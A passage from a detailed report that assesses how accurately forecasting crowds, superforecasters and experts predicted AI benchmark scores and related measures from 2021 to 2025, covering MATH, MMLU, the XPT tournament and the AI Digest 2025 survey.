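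The Hypermind contest had two more forecast dates after June 2023, and no one appears to have published scores for either. Steinhardt scored six of the contest's sixteen results, which covered four benchmarks on four dates. In 2023 he scored only MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks he considered most notable, so the published record has no later scores for Something Something v2 and CIFAR-10, where the crowd's 2022 intervals had contained the results. The crowd may have continued to do well on those two, so Hypermind probably looks somewhat worse in the published record than it would in a full count.

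The 2021 forecasts for MATH can still be checked, because a score from any earlier date is a minimum for every later one.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | MATH median for June 2024 | MATH median for June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, August 2021 | 31% | 52% |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | 83% | 88% |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | 80.7% | |
| Metaculus crowd, August 2023 | 88.9% | |
| Documented minimum | 69.6% (June 2023) | 94.8% (January 2025) |

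The second minimum comes from a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), about the best score by the start of 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%. By 2025 the best reported score on a 500-problem subset of the test was at least 97.3%.

In 2021 the Hypermind crowd's range for June 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%. The June 2023 score was already above that range, two years before the forecast date. Removing Hypermind's cap on spread would hardly have helped, because the crowd's median of 52% was much too low. A symmetric interval around that median would have to run from about 9% to 95% to contain the January 2025 score, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

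The crowd expected a rise of 2.68 in log-odds between 2021 and June 2025. The actual rise by January 2025 was 5.50, about twice as much. The relative error was smaller than for June 2022.

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts of July 2022 were more accurate. Its median of 88% for June 2025 was at least seven points too low, and in log-odds the score rose about one and a half times as much as the crowd expected. The median alone doesn't show whether the crowd's 80% interval contained the result, because that also depends on the spread of the forecast. For MMLU the crowd's medians were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. The June 2023 score of 86.4% is a lower bound on later scores, but it is below both medians, so it doesn't show whether either was too high or too low.

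Official resolutions have been slow. In October 2025, Metaculus still listed its MATH question as closed and awaiting resolution, although it had scheduled the resolution for 29 August.

### The dispute over calculators

In August 2023, a few weeks after the second round closed, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed this out, and another replied that the score would not count, saying he had ruled out calculators and scripts in an early 2022 comment on Barnett's question. The second reader had evidently helped build the dataset, since he referred to the human results that "we collected".

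He argued that code changes what the test measures. Many competition problems ask for a whole number below 1,000, and a short script can try every candidate until one works. A system that does this shows that it can write a script, but its score is little evidence that it can solve the problem without one. The competitions forbid calculators, and so did the researchers who measured human performance on MATH. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

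One objection was that the distinction is arbitrary, because a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a neural network could in theory contain its own calculator. He answered that exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic, even though the brain is also a kind of computer. That is a reasonable way to define the skill he wanted to measure.

It is unclear whether the contest prohibited calculators. The Hypermind rules, which Metaculus copied, did not mention them. The rules let models use "scratch space" for their working and train in any way that did not use the test problems. The restriction was in a comment under a different question, and a reader who checked the Metaculus text found nothing that excluded the new score. Steinhardt evidently had no such restriction in mind when he made his forecast, because he listed calculators among the possible improvements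 to MATH scores. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if an industry laboratory published a paper focused on mathematics.

The ruling did not affect the June 2023 result, but it raises the minimum for June 2024 from 69.6% to 84.3%. With calculators allowed, the 2022 medians for that date from Steinhardt (80.7%) and the Metaculus crowd (83%) were therefore too low. The Hypermind crowd's 31% was far too low under either rule.

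### Metaculus forecasts of AI progress before 2023

The good MATH and MMLU forecasts of July 2022 were a small part of Metaculus's record on AI. The July 2021 analysis that Lifland had cited covered 64 resolved AI questions on the site. It found weak evidence of excessive optimism, which on its own would have been a reason for forecasters to lower their benchmark forecasts.

A later tournament explains much of the conflict. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prizes, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Open Philanthropy published a staff member's analysis of them, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Some questions asked for the best score on particular benchmarks. The rest concerned computing power, the number of research papers in various fields, and economic measures such as the market value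 of technology companies.

Prieto calculated the percentile of each result in the crowd's final distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, results should fall above and below the median equally often. Prieto found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions together, but the crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though chance could explain this.

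The July 2021 analysis may have mixed questions in the same way. If so, its weak evidence of optimism is of little use for judging forecasts of test scores. The other groups of questions are also doubtful measures of AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and Prieto noted that several of the top machines had none of the graphics chips that AI developers use.

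Two of the benchmark questions asked for the best scores in June 2021 on tests in which a system labels each part of an image as, for example, road or pedestrian. On Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 83.32% to 83.42%, and the result was 84.30%. The error was about one point, but the result fell at the 99th percentile of the distribution. On PASCAL-Context, the middle half ran from 58.94% to 59.01%, and the result of 60.50% fell at the 97th percentile.

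Here the main fault was width. Prieto thought that the PASCAL-Context crowd had settled on the current record as months went by without a new one, and then a new result arrived after the question closed to forecasts. A median close to the current record can be sensible when a benchmark is moving slowly. But the crowd left almost no probability for a rise of one or two points. (The Cityscapes case is murkier, because the record on a public leaderboard was above the crowd's forecast the whole time.)

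None of the tournament's largest misses resembled the Minerva case, in which a paper released on the last day far exceeded the old record. The crowd's forecasts were no worse on questions with longer horizons. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a flat distribution, but the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions. Top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered an earlier, smaller series of AI questions in 2019 and 2020, and the average score on its 11 resolved numerical questions was 1.77.

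## The 2022 persuasion tournament and its results by 2025

While Steinhardt was publishing his forecasts in July 2022, superforecasters and experts were forecasting the same two benchmarks in a much larger project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October of that year. Most of it concerned threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. The organisers added questions about the next few years to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future.

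The tournament had 169 participants. The institute's results list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses the two numbers. Most of the experts worked in universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and only some specialised in AI.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants submitted the last forecasts on 31 October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, far more time than Hypermind's prizes of about $8 per question could have paid for.

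The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Results for distant questions, such as those about 2100, would come too late to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other people's forecasts. The benchmark questions for 2024 resolved soon enough to score against real results.

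The tournament had 59 questions, though the institute counts 172, presumably because many asked about several dates. Three of the 59 asked for the best scores in 2024 and 2030 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of answering questions about long texts. Another asked for the year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

For numerical questions, forecasters gave their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the 5th and 95th form a 90% interval. The organisers took the median of each percentile across the group. For the date of advanced AI, for example, the superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120.

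An interval built this way is about as wide as a typical member's, and it does not widen when members disagree. If half of a group gives 40 to 60 and the other half gives 70 to 90, the group's interval is 55 to 75, while an average of the two distributions would run from about 40 to 90. The XPT intervals therefore lack the extra width that can let a crowd forecast contain the result when most of its members' intervals miss it.

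### The superforecasters' first attempt at MATH

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Most first-stage forecasts date from around July 2022, just after Minerva had raised the record to 50.3%. Anyone who knew about Minerva and chose 55% would have been almost certain that the record would rise by less than five points in two more years. More likely, many superforecasters had not heard of it.

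The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt thought the experts might have known about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters might have run out of time in the first stage. He still thought the low forecasts showed that the superforecasters' intuitions about AI were poorly calibrated. The record passed 55% within a year, when OpenAI reported a score of 69.6%, so the original interval would have missed by at least 14.6 points.

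Over about three months, the superforecasters raised their upper end by at least 34 points, to between about 89% and 95% by October. This range follows from Steinhardt's later comparison with Metaculus. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd's median for 2024 was 88.9%. The crowd gave a 25% chance to a result above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance to one above the experts' 95th percentile, which was 95%. The superforecasters' figure must therefore have been above the crowd's median and below the experts' figure.

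Some participants had learned from the 2021 contest. One cited Steinhardt's report on its first-year results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

The revision corrected the forecast, but a 95th percentile should already allow for news of this kind. Evans wanted a long upper tail because few teams had tried MATH by mid-2022. The superforecasters lengthened their own upper tail only after someone had made a serious attempt.

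### Narrower intervals that were better placed

The 2024 results were not yet known in 2023, so Steinhardt used the Metaculus crowd's August 2023 forecast as a stand-in. He chose it because the crowd had nearly a year of extra information, including GPT-4's scores. Both XPT groups had lower medians than Metaculus on both tests, so he focused on the upper ends of their forecasts. If forecasters' 95th percentiles are well calibrated, better-informed people should on average give about a 5% chance to results above them.

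| Forecast made in 2022 for 2024 | MATH median | MATH 95th percentile | Metaculus chance of a higher MATH score | Metaculus chance of an MMLU score above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, final stage | Below 80% | About 89% to 95% | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts, final stage | 80% | 95% | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 80.7% | 97.5% | 7% | |

The Metaculus crowd saw a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed a certain score, while the superforecasters had put the chance of exceeding that same score at 5%.

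The experts' intervals were narrower than the superforecasters', measured from the median to the 95th percentile. On MATH that distance was 15 points for the experts and more for the superforecasters. Since the superforecasters' upper end was also lower, their median must have been below 80%, which is where the first cell of the table comes from. The superforecasters allowed for more uncertainty, but their median was too low for the extra width to help. The experts looked better because their intervals were higher.

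The experts were still probably too sure of themselves. Steinhardt's median was almost the same as theirs, but the upper end of his interval was 2.5 points higher, and the Metaculus crowd thought a result above his upper end was half as likely as one above theirs. In log-odds, the upper half of his interval was about 40% wider than theirs. He attributed the extra width to practice, since most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

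After the comparison, he ranked the XPT experts above the XPT superforecasters, and both above Hypermind. This reversed the low opinion of experts' forecasts that he had formed from informal conversations in 2022. He thought much of the improvement might be because the experts in the tournament had written down numbers and had a little money at stake.

The method's weakness is that it treated a forecast as the actual result. The Metaculus crowd's last MATH forecast for June 2023 had been too high. If its forecast for 2024 was also too high, Steinhardt's test was too harsh on both groups.

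### The 2025 assessment

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute assessed these questions, and its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score achieved | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score achieved | 7.2% | 25.0% |
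| QuALITY score achieved | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches Olympiad gold level, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The post does not define the probability assigned to a score. For the Olympiad it is presumably the chance of a gold medal by July 2025. For the three tests it is most likely the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. It can't be the chance of that exact score, which would be close to zero for any spread-out distribution.

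The MATH question probably resolved on a score from around the middle of 2024, judging by a rough calculation from the experts' forecast. Their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, so a 21.4% chance of the result or better would put the result between the two. It would be about 87% if the upper half of their distribution followed a normal curve, and about 90% if they spread the probability evenly between the two points. Both scores are plausible for 2024, since GPT-4 with code had reached 84.3% by August 2023 and the record was 94.8% by January 2025. The January 2025 score would not fit, because the experts gave only about a 5% chance to anything that high.

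On this reading, the MATH result fell at the superforecasters' 91st percentile, the MMLU result at their 93rd and the QuALITY result at their 80th. For the experts, the percentiles were the 79th, 75th and 57th. All six are inside a 90% interval, which ends at the 95th percentile, although Steinhardt's check had suggested that results might well fall beyond that point. But the superforecasters' margin was small, and 80% intervals from the same distributions would have missed the MATH and MMLU results.

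What the superforecasters' 9.3% probability for the MATH result implies about their individual intervals depends on whether it is an average or a median. If it is an average, a few people could account for most of it. Suppose one superforecaster in five gave the result a 40% chance and the rest gave it 1.6%. The average would still be about 9.3%, but four out of five intervals would have missed the result. If 9.3% is the median, at least half of the superforecasters had intervals that reached high enough. The figures show that the groups' forecasts were centred too low, but they are much weaker evidence of how many individual intervals contained the results.

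The institute says the scores on all three tests were significantly higher than forecasters had anticipated. This is fair for the superforecasters, but the experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, which would put it just above their median.

If the three tests are independent, luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' record. All three results landed in the top 20.1% of their distributions, which would happen to a calibrated group less than 1% of the time. For the experts, all three landed in the top 43.5%, which would happen about 8% of the time. But the same few language models drove all three scores. If the results always rose and fell together, the chances would be about 20% for the superforecasters and 44% for the experts, and neither record would be surprising.

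Of the four questions, only the Olympiad result clearly fell outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. An AI reached gold level in July 2025, which they had given a 2.3% chance. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance, which puts the date just inside a 90% interval and just outside an 80% one. Lifland's revised median of 2033 was also years too late.

The Olympiad question is weaker evidence than the other three that forecasters expected too little, because it asked for a date. It could resolve by 2025 only if an AI won early. If AI systems had still been failing at the Olympiad in 2025, as both groups considered most likely, the question would have stayed open and nobody would have counted it as a good forecast. The three test scores were due in 2024 whatever happened, so they don't have this bias.

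### Who the experts were

The experts' advantage on AI may rest on the forecasts of very few people. Hadshar reports answers from nine AI experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters on the date of advanced AI. Only five AI experts answered whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence existed. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing two or three of them could have noticeably changed the experts' median.

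It is also unclear how much the experts knew about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, took part and was more worried about AI than most. According to his account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers seemed to him to have chosen experts because they had a respectable publication on one of the tournament's risks. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so he could have missed the specialists.

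The blog Planned Obsolescence, drawing on Steinhardt's 2023 comparison, cited the XPT as one sign that machine-learning researchers were getting better at anticipating benchmark scores. The XPT is weak evidence of this if few of its experts were machine-learning researchers.

McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Some of the teams' written arguments that advanced AI was a long way off cited the poor record of past predictions and claimed that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Prieto later found that Metaculus had been too pessimistic about benchmark scores.

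### What debate did to the forecasts

The organisers designed the tournament on the assumption that people would move towards the better argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the attempts at persuasion across too many questions. They assigned each participant at least 15 and encouraged people to look at more. He would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements.

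During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts rose by 35%. Such convergence makes a group look more certain without giving it more information.

Discussion may have made the experts' forecasts worse on at least one question, about the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030. Both groups' final forecasts were about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post, citing the tournament's report, noted that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecasts after talking to the superforecasters. The superforecasters had raised theirs, but by less. A leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, well above the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024. The blog predicted a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

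### Accuracy outside AI

Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations behind the median participant.

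By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

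In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology. Specialists may tend to expect faster progress in their own field, in which case the AI experts did well because theirs happened to be moving quickly. With only two fields, it is hard to tell whether this explains their results or whether they had real insight into AI. Later evidence from AI alone can't settle the question, although AI experts have continued to come closer than superforecasters. Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts were closer but still too slow.

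Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

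Assuming no change would have been a poor way to forecast the benchmarks, as it would have left MATH at 50.3%. Extending Steinhardt's reduced trend from Minerva's score to June 2024 gives 92%, while both groups' median forecasts were 80% or lower. Without the reduction, the trend would have passed 100% before the end of 2023, so a forecaster following it still had to judge how quickly it would flatten.

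The tournament also asked about 2030 results on the same three tests, and the two groups' forecasts differed little or not at all. The MATH record is already so close to 100% that the 2030 question about it can do little more to separate good forecasters of AI from bad ones.

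## The one-year survey of forecasts for 2025

With MATH scores close to 100%, forecasters needed harder tests. On 30 November 2024 AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, opened a survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. It covered the best scores on five benchmarks, the risk ratings OpenAI gives its models, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and summarises the answers. Lifland, who had entered the 2021 Hypermind contest, also ruled on the results and chose the scoring method. He wrote in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason.

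The survey closed on 20 January 2025 with 421 respondents, most of whom had found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. About 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Because the respondents expected fast progress, they were less likely than earlier forecasters to set their benchmark forecasts too low.

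### Five benchmarks and their results

RE-Bench, built by the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as improving a small language model. A score of 0 matches the starting code, a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, and scores can exceed 1. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix 500 real bugs from public Python projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has hundreds of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

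| Benchmark | Best score given in the survey (after o3) | Median forecast | Result | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers then updated some of the starting scores. The median forecast is the median of the respondents' medians.

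Every median forecast was closer to the result than the 2021 crowd's median forecast for MATH had been. Cybench and OSWorld scores rose faster than the median respondent expected, SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly, and the other two median forecasts were almost exact.

The forecast matched the result on RE-Bench partly because of which systems people happened to test. The result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, although the question asked about all seven. Epoch AI's analyst thought that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. If so, the median forecast of 1.1 was too low. That forecast was already ambitious, because a human engineer in the top tenth scored 1.22 in eight hours.

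Epoch AI had run many models on SWE-bench Verified, and between them they had solved 87% of the problems. The 88% forecast therefore implied that a single system would solve about as many problems as all those models combined. Respondents who forecast high scores argued that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies trained specifically to do well on the test, and that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range. Some also started from o3's 71.7%. The organisers did not accept that score because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem, and a working programmer cannot use the hidden tests to pick the best of five fixes. The best score the organisers accepted was 62% at the end of December 2024.

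The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, made the same error in *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared its forecast of 85% by the middle of 2025 with the actual best score of 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow.

Beliefs about the long-run future made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

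### Why the Cybench forecasts were too low

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. From those explanations, Epoch AI's analyst guessed two main reasons for the 20-point miss on Cybench. Some respondents called the test hard and did not extend the existing trend in scores. Many also expected companies to keep quiet about progress, because a high score in hacking would suggest dangerous abilities and attract scrutiny.

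Anthropic published its score anyway. Forecasters had reason to consider that companies might keep their scores secret, since the question covered only reported results. But this was more a reason to extend the lower end of the interval than to lower the whole forecast. A forecaster who saw a one-in-three chance that companies would stop reporting still had to estimate what they would report if they continued.

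The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a rise from 35% to 62%, which is 1.11 in log-odds. The same log-odds rise from 45% would have led to a forecast of about 71%. If respondents mostly reasoned from the score they were given, the outdated figure could account for nearly half of the miss.

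The result is slightly uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, noted on Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. With all 40 tasks, the score would have been either 80% or 82.5%.

### FrontierMath before and after o3

The FrontierMath median of 40% looks like the best forecast in the survey, but it combines two groups who expected very different things. People who answered before the o3 announcement knew of a best score of 2%, on a benchmark less than two months old. OpenAI then reported about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median afterwards about 10 points too high, which puts them near 11% and 50%. (The analyst wrote "30%" and "10%", but he must have meant percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues reported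 that o3's 24% had already passed the early median.)

The leaderboard lists 138 people who forecast before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 who forecast after. If nearly all the early forecasts for FrontierMath were below 40%, the combined median was close to the later group's lower quartile. This calculation is rough because not everyone answered the FrontierMath question, but it suggests that the combined median was accurate partly because of when the survey ran. If OpenAI had announced o3 three weeks later, far more people would have answered without knowing about it, and the median would have been much lower.

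As with MATH in 2021, the early forecasters relied too much on a record score that few teams had seriously tried to beat. Cotra answered about a week before the o3 announcement. FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she clearly underestimated progress, and she overestimated it on nearly all the others.

The later forecasters seem to have overreacted to o3, though less than the 10 points suggests. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, and the organisers marked it as unconfirmed because they did not know whether o3 had stayed within the survey's limit on cost. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's test, on which o3 had scored at most about 18.7%. By Epoch AI's measurements the score therefore rose by 22 points during 2025, while the later group expected a rise of about 26. About half of that group's error came from the change of evaluator. (OpenAI commissioned the benchmark from Epoch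 AI and has access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions.)

Epoch AI's analyst had made a larger error himself in May 2025, when he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He assumed that models would soon solve most of the undergraduate- and graduate-level problems, which made up about three-quarters of the total. He later decided that the difficulty levels were a poor guide to what models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without proving it. He also thought he had changed his mind too much after o3.

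### A benchmark that changed during the year

The OSWorld result is the least reliable of the five. In July 2025 XLANG, the research group that made the benchmark, addressed more than 300 issues and replaced it with OSWorld-Verified. Epoch AI found that the update had affected most of the task instructions and that XLANG had since changed about 10% of them again. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live data from the web.

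The survey question predated the new version. A trader argued that scores on the new version should not count, in a comment on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a play-money betting market that used the survey's rules. Lifland replied that he would use the original benchmark as best he could. If its developers could not supply a score, he would estimate one or cancel the question.

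Scores are difficult to convert between the versions because the change affected systems differently. One trader collected the available pairs of scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the new version. OpenAI's computer-using agent had scored 33% to 36% on the original and about 31% on the new version.

Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. Simular (2025) had announced a score of 72.6% for its Agent S on 16 December, presumably on the new version. If so, the organisers accepted the new version's score without adjusting it. Applying the gaps for the Anthropic and OpenAI systems to Simular's score gives a crude estimate of 63% to 78% for the original benchmark. The median forecast of 60% was below this whole range.

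Simular said its result exceeded human performance, citing a human score of 72.36%. That score came from computer science students who worked on the original tasks, so the comparison has the same weakness as the forecast question.

A smaller crowd with about half a year of extra information came closer. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 11 forecasters had a median of 72.3% by June 2025, with a middle half from 62.9% to 82.3%. Eleven people are too few to say much about Metaculus' accuracy in general.

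### How many intervals held

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each of their forecasts. Epoch AI published the number of valid intervals and the percentage that contained the result, and the counts below are calculated from those figures.

| Question | People who answered | Valid 80% intervals | Intervals that held | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 129 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 127 | 87.0% |
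| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 91 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 109 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 101 | 76.5% |
| **All five benchmarks** | | **684** | **557** | **81.4%** |
| AI companies' revenue | 317 | 111 | 64 | 57.7% |
| Public concern about AI | 317 | 111 | 81 | 73.0% |

Pooled across the benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the result almost exactly 80% of the time. That is far better calibration than people have achieved in most studies from other fields.

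An accurate median did not guarantee good coverage. The Cybench median was 20 points too low, yet 70% of the intervals contained the result, so many respondents must have allowed for a much higher score than they expected. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, but almost a quarter of the intervals missed the result. Many of those misses probably came from people who answered before o3, though Epoch AI did not publish coverage separately for the two groups.

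The 684 intervals are much weaker evidence than 684 independent intervals would be, because they concern only five outcomes. If they were independent, the standard error of the pooled coverage would be about 1.5 points. It is about 3.4 points when estimated from the variation in coverage between questions, about the same as for 130 independent intervals. This estimate still treats the five questions as independent, although all of them depended on how fast AI improved in the same year. However, the results came from several developers, including Google, Anthropic and Simular, whereas GPT-4 alone had set both records in June 2023.

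Even so, if a new model had sharply raised all five scores in December 2025, coverage would have dropped on every question at once. Epoch AI did not publish how many of each respondent's five intervals contained the result, so it is unclear whether most respondents were reasonably calibrated or whether some people's very wide intervals offset others' narrow ones.

Only 36% to 39% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more practised or more careful than the rest. If the others had given intervals that contained the result half the time, coverage for all respondents would have been about 62%. Nobody knows what intervals the others would have given, so the 81% coverage applies only to the people who gave valid intervals.

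The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI corrected the result after publishing its analysis and did not state whether it had recalculated the coverage. A higher result would have turned some hits into misses and some misses into hits, with more new misses than new hits if most intervals lay around or below 60%. Even a ten-point drop in OSWorld coverage would lower the pooled figure by just under two points.

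### Revenue was harder to forecast

Respondents to the same survey did much worse on a question that was not about test scores. They forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained the result.

Part of the error came from another outdated starting figure. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but Epoch AI's analyst estimated that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach about 3.4 times its starting level, which would have been nearly $22 billion with the corrected figure. That would still have been far too low, because revenue actually reached about 4.8 times its starting level.

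Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. Cotra confused them when she forecast about $17 billion, which happened to be very close to the total for 2025. But she concluded that the confusion probably hadn't affected her answer, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate. Epoch AI's analyst also doubted that the confusion explained much. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the whole year.

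Respondents overestimated, however, how many Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the result was 0.625%. Adding both questions to the five benchmarks lowers pooled coverage to 77.5% of 906 intervals.

Epoch AI's analyst suggested that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. The scale may also matter. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so an interval that ended at 95% left out few possible high scores. Revenue has no such limit, so it could exceed an interval that ended at $25 billion by any amount.

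### Carlini's survey for 2027 and 2030

Some overconfidence can be seen before there are any results. In November 2024, a few days before AI Digest opened its survey, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024). Half were yes-or-no questions. For the others, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer in 2027 or 2030. One of these was about the share of other participants that the best available AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

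In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) looked at the answers to the programming question the following February and concluded that at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the result. The intervals alone are enough to calculate this limit on coverage, which is the largest share of them that contain the same possible result.

Suppose five readers say the AI will beat 50% to 80% of participants and five others say 90% to 99%. No result falls in both ranges, so at least five of the ten must be wrong. If all ten had given the wider range of 50% to 99%, they could all have been right. Carlini's readers could have entered 0 to 100, but many chose narrow ranges in different places.

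Intervals that barely overlap on one question would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated people with different information sometimes disagree sharply. Carlini reported that readers were overconfident on every question, which is harder to explain by differences in information. His published limit of one half is for the programming question, though, and may not be typical of the others. The overlap test also cannot show whether the intervals were too high or too low, since that depends on the results.

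The timing of the answers may explain some of the disagreement. Carlini thought o3 probably already beat more than 90% of participants in such contests, and readers who answered before o3 was announced would have had little reason to expect this so soon. Their ranges should still have been wide, because the question gave AI developers more than two years to improve.

The AI Digest respondents did much better than Carlini's readers, but the two surveys are hard to compare. Carlini's readers forecast two to five years ahead instead of one, and they gave 90% intervals instead of 80% intervals.

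Carlini wrote in February 2025 that it was too early to grade the answers. He had promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how accurate their predictions had been so far, but he does not appear to have published any grades. The earliest forecast date is in 2027.

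## Expert panels and task-length forecasts for 2026

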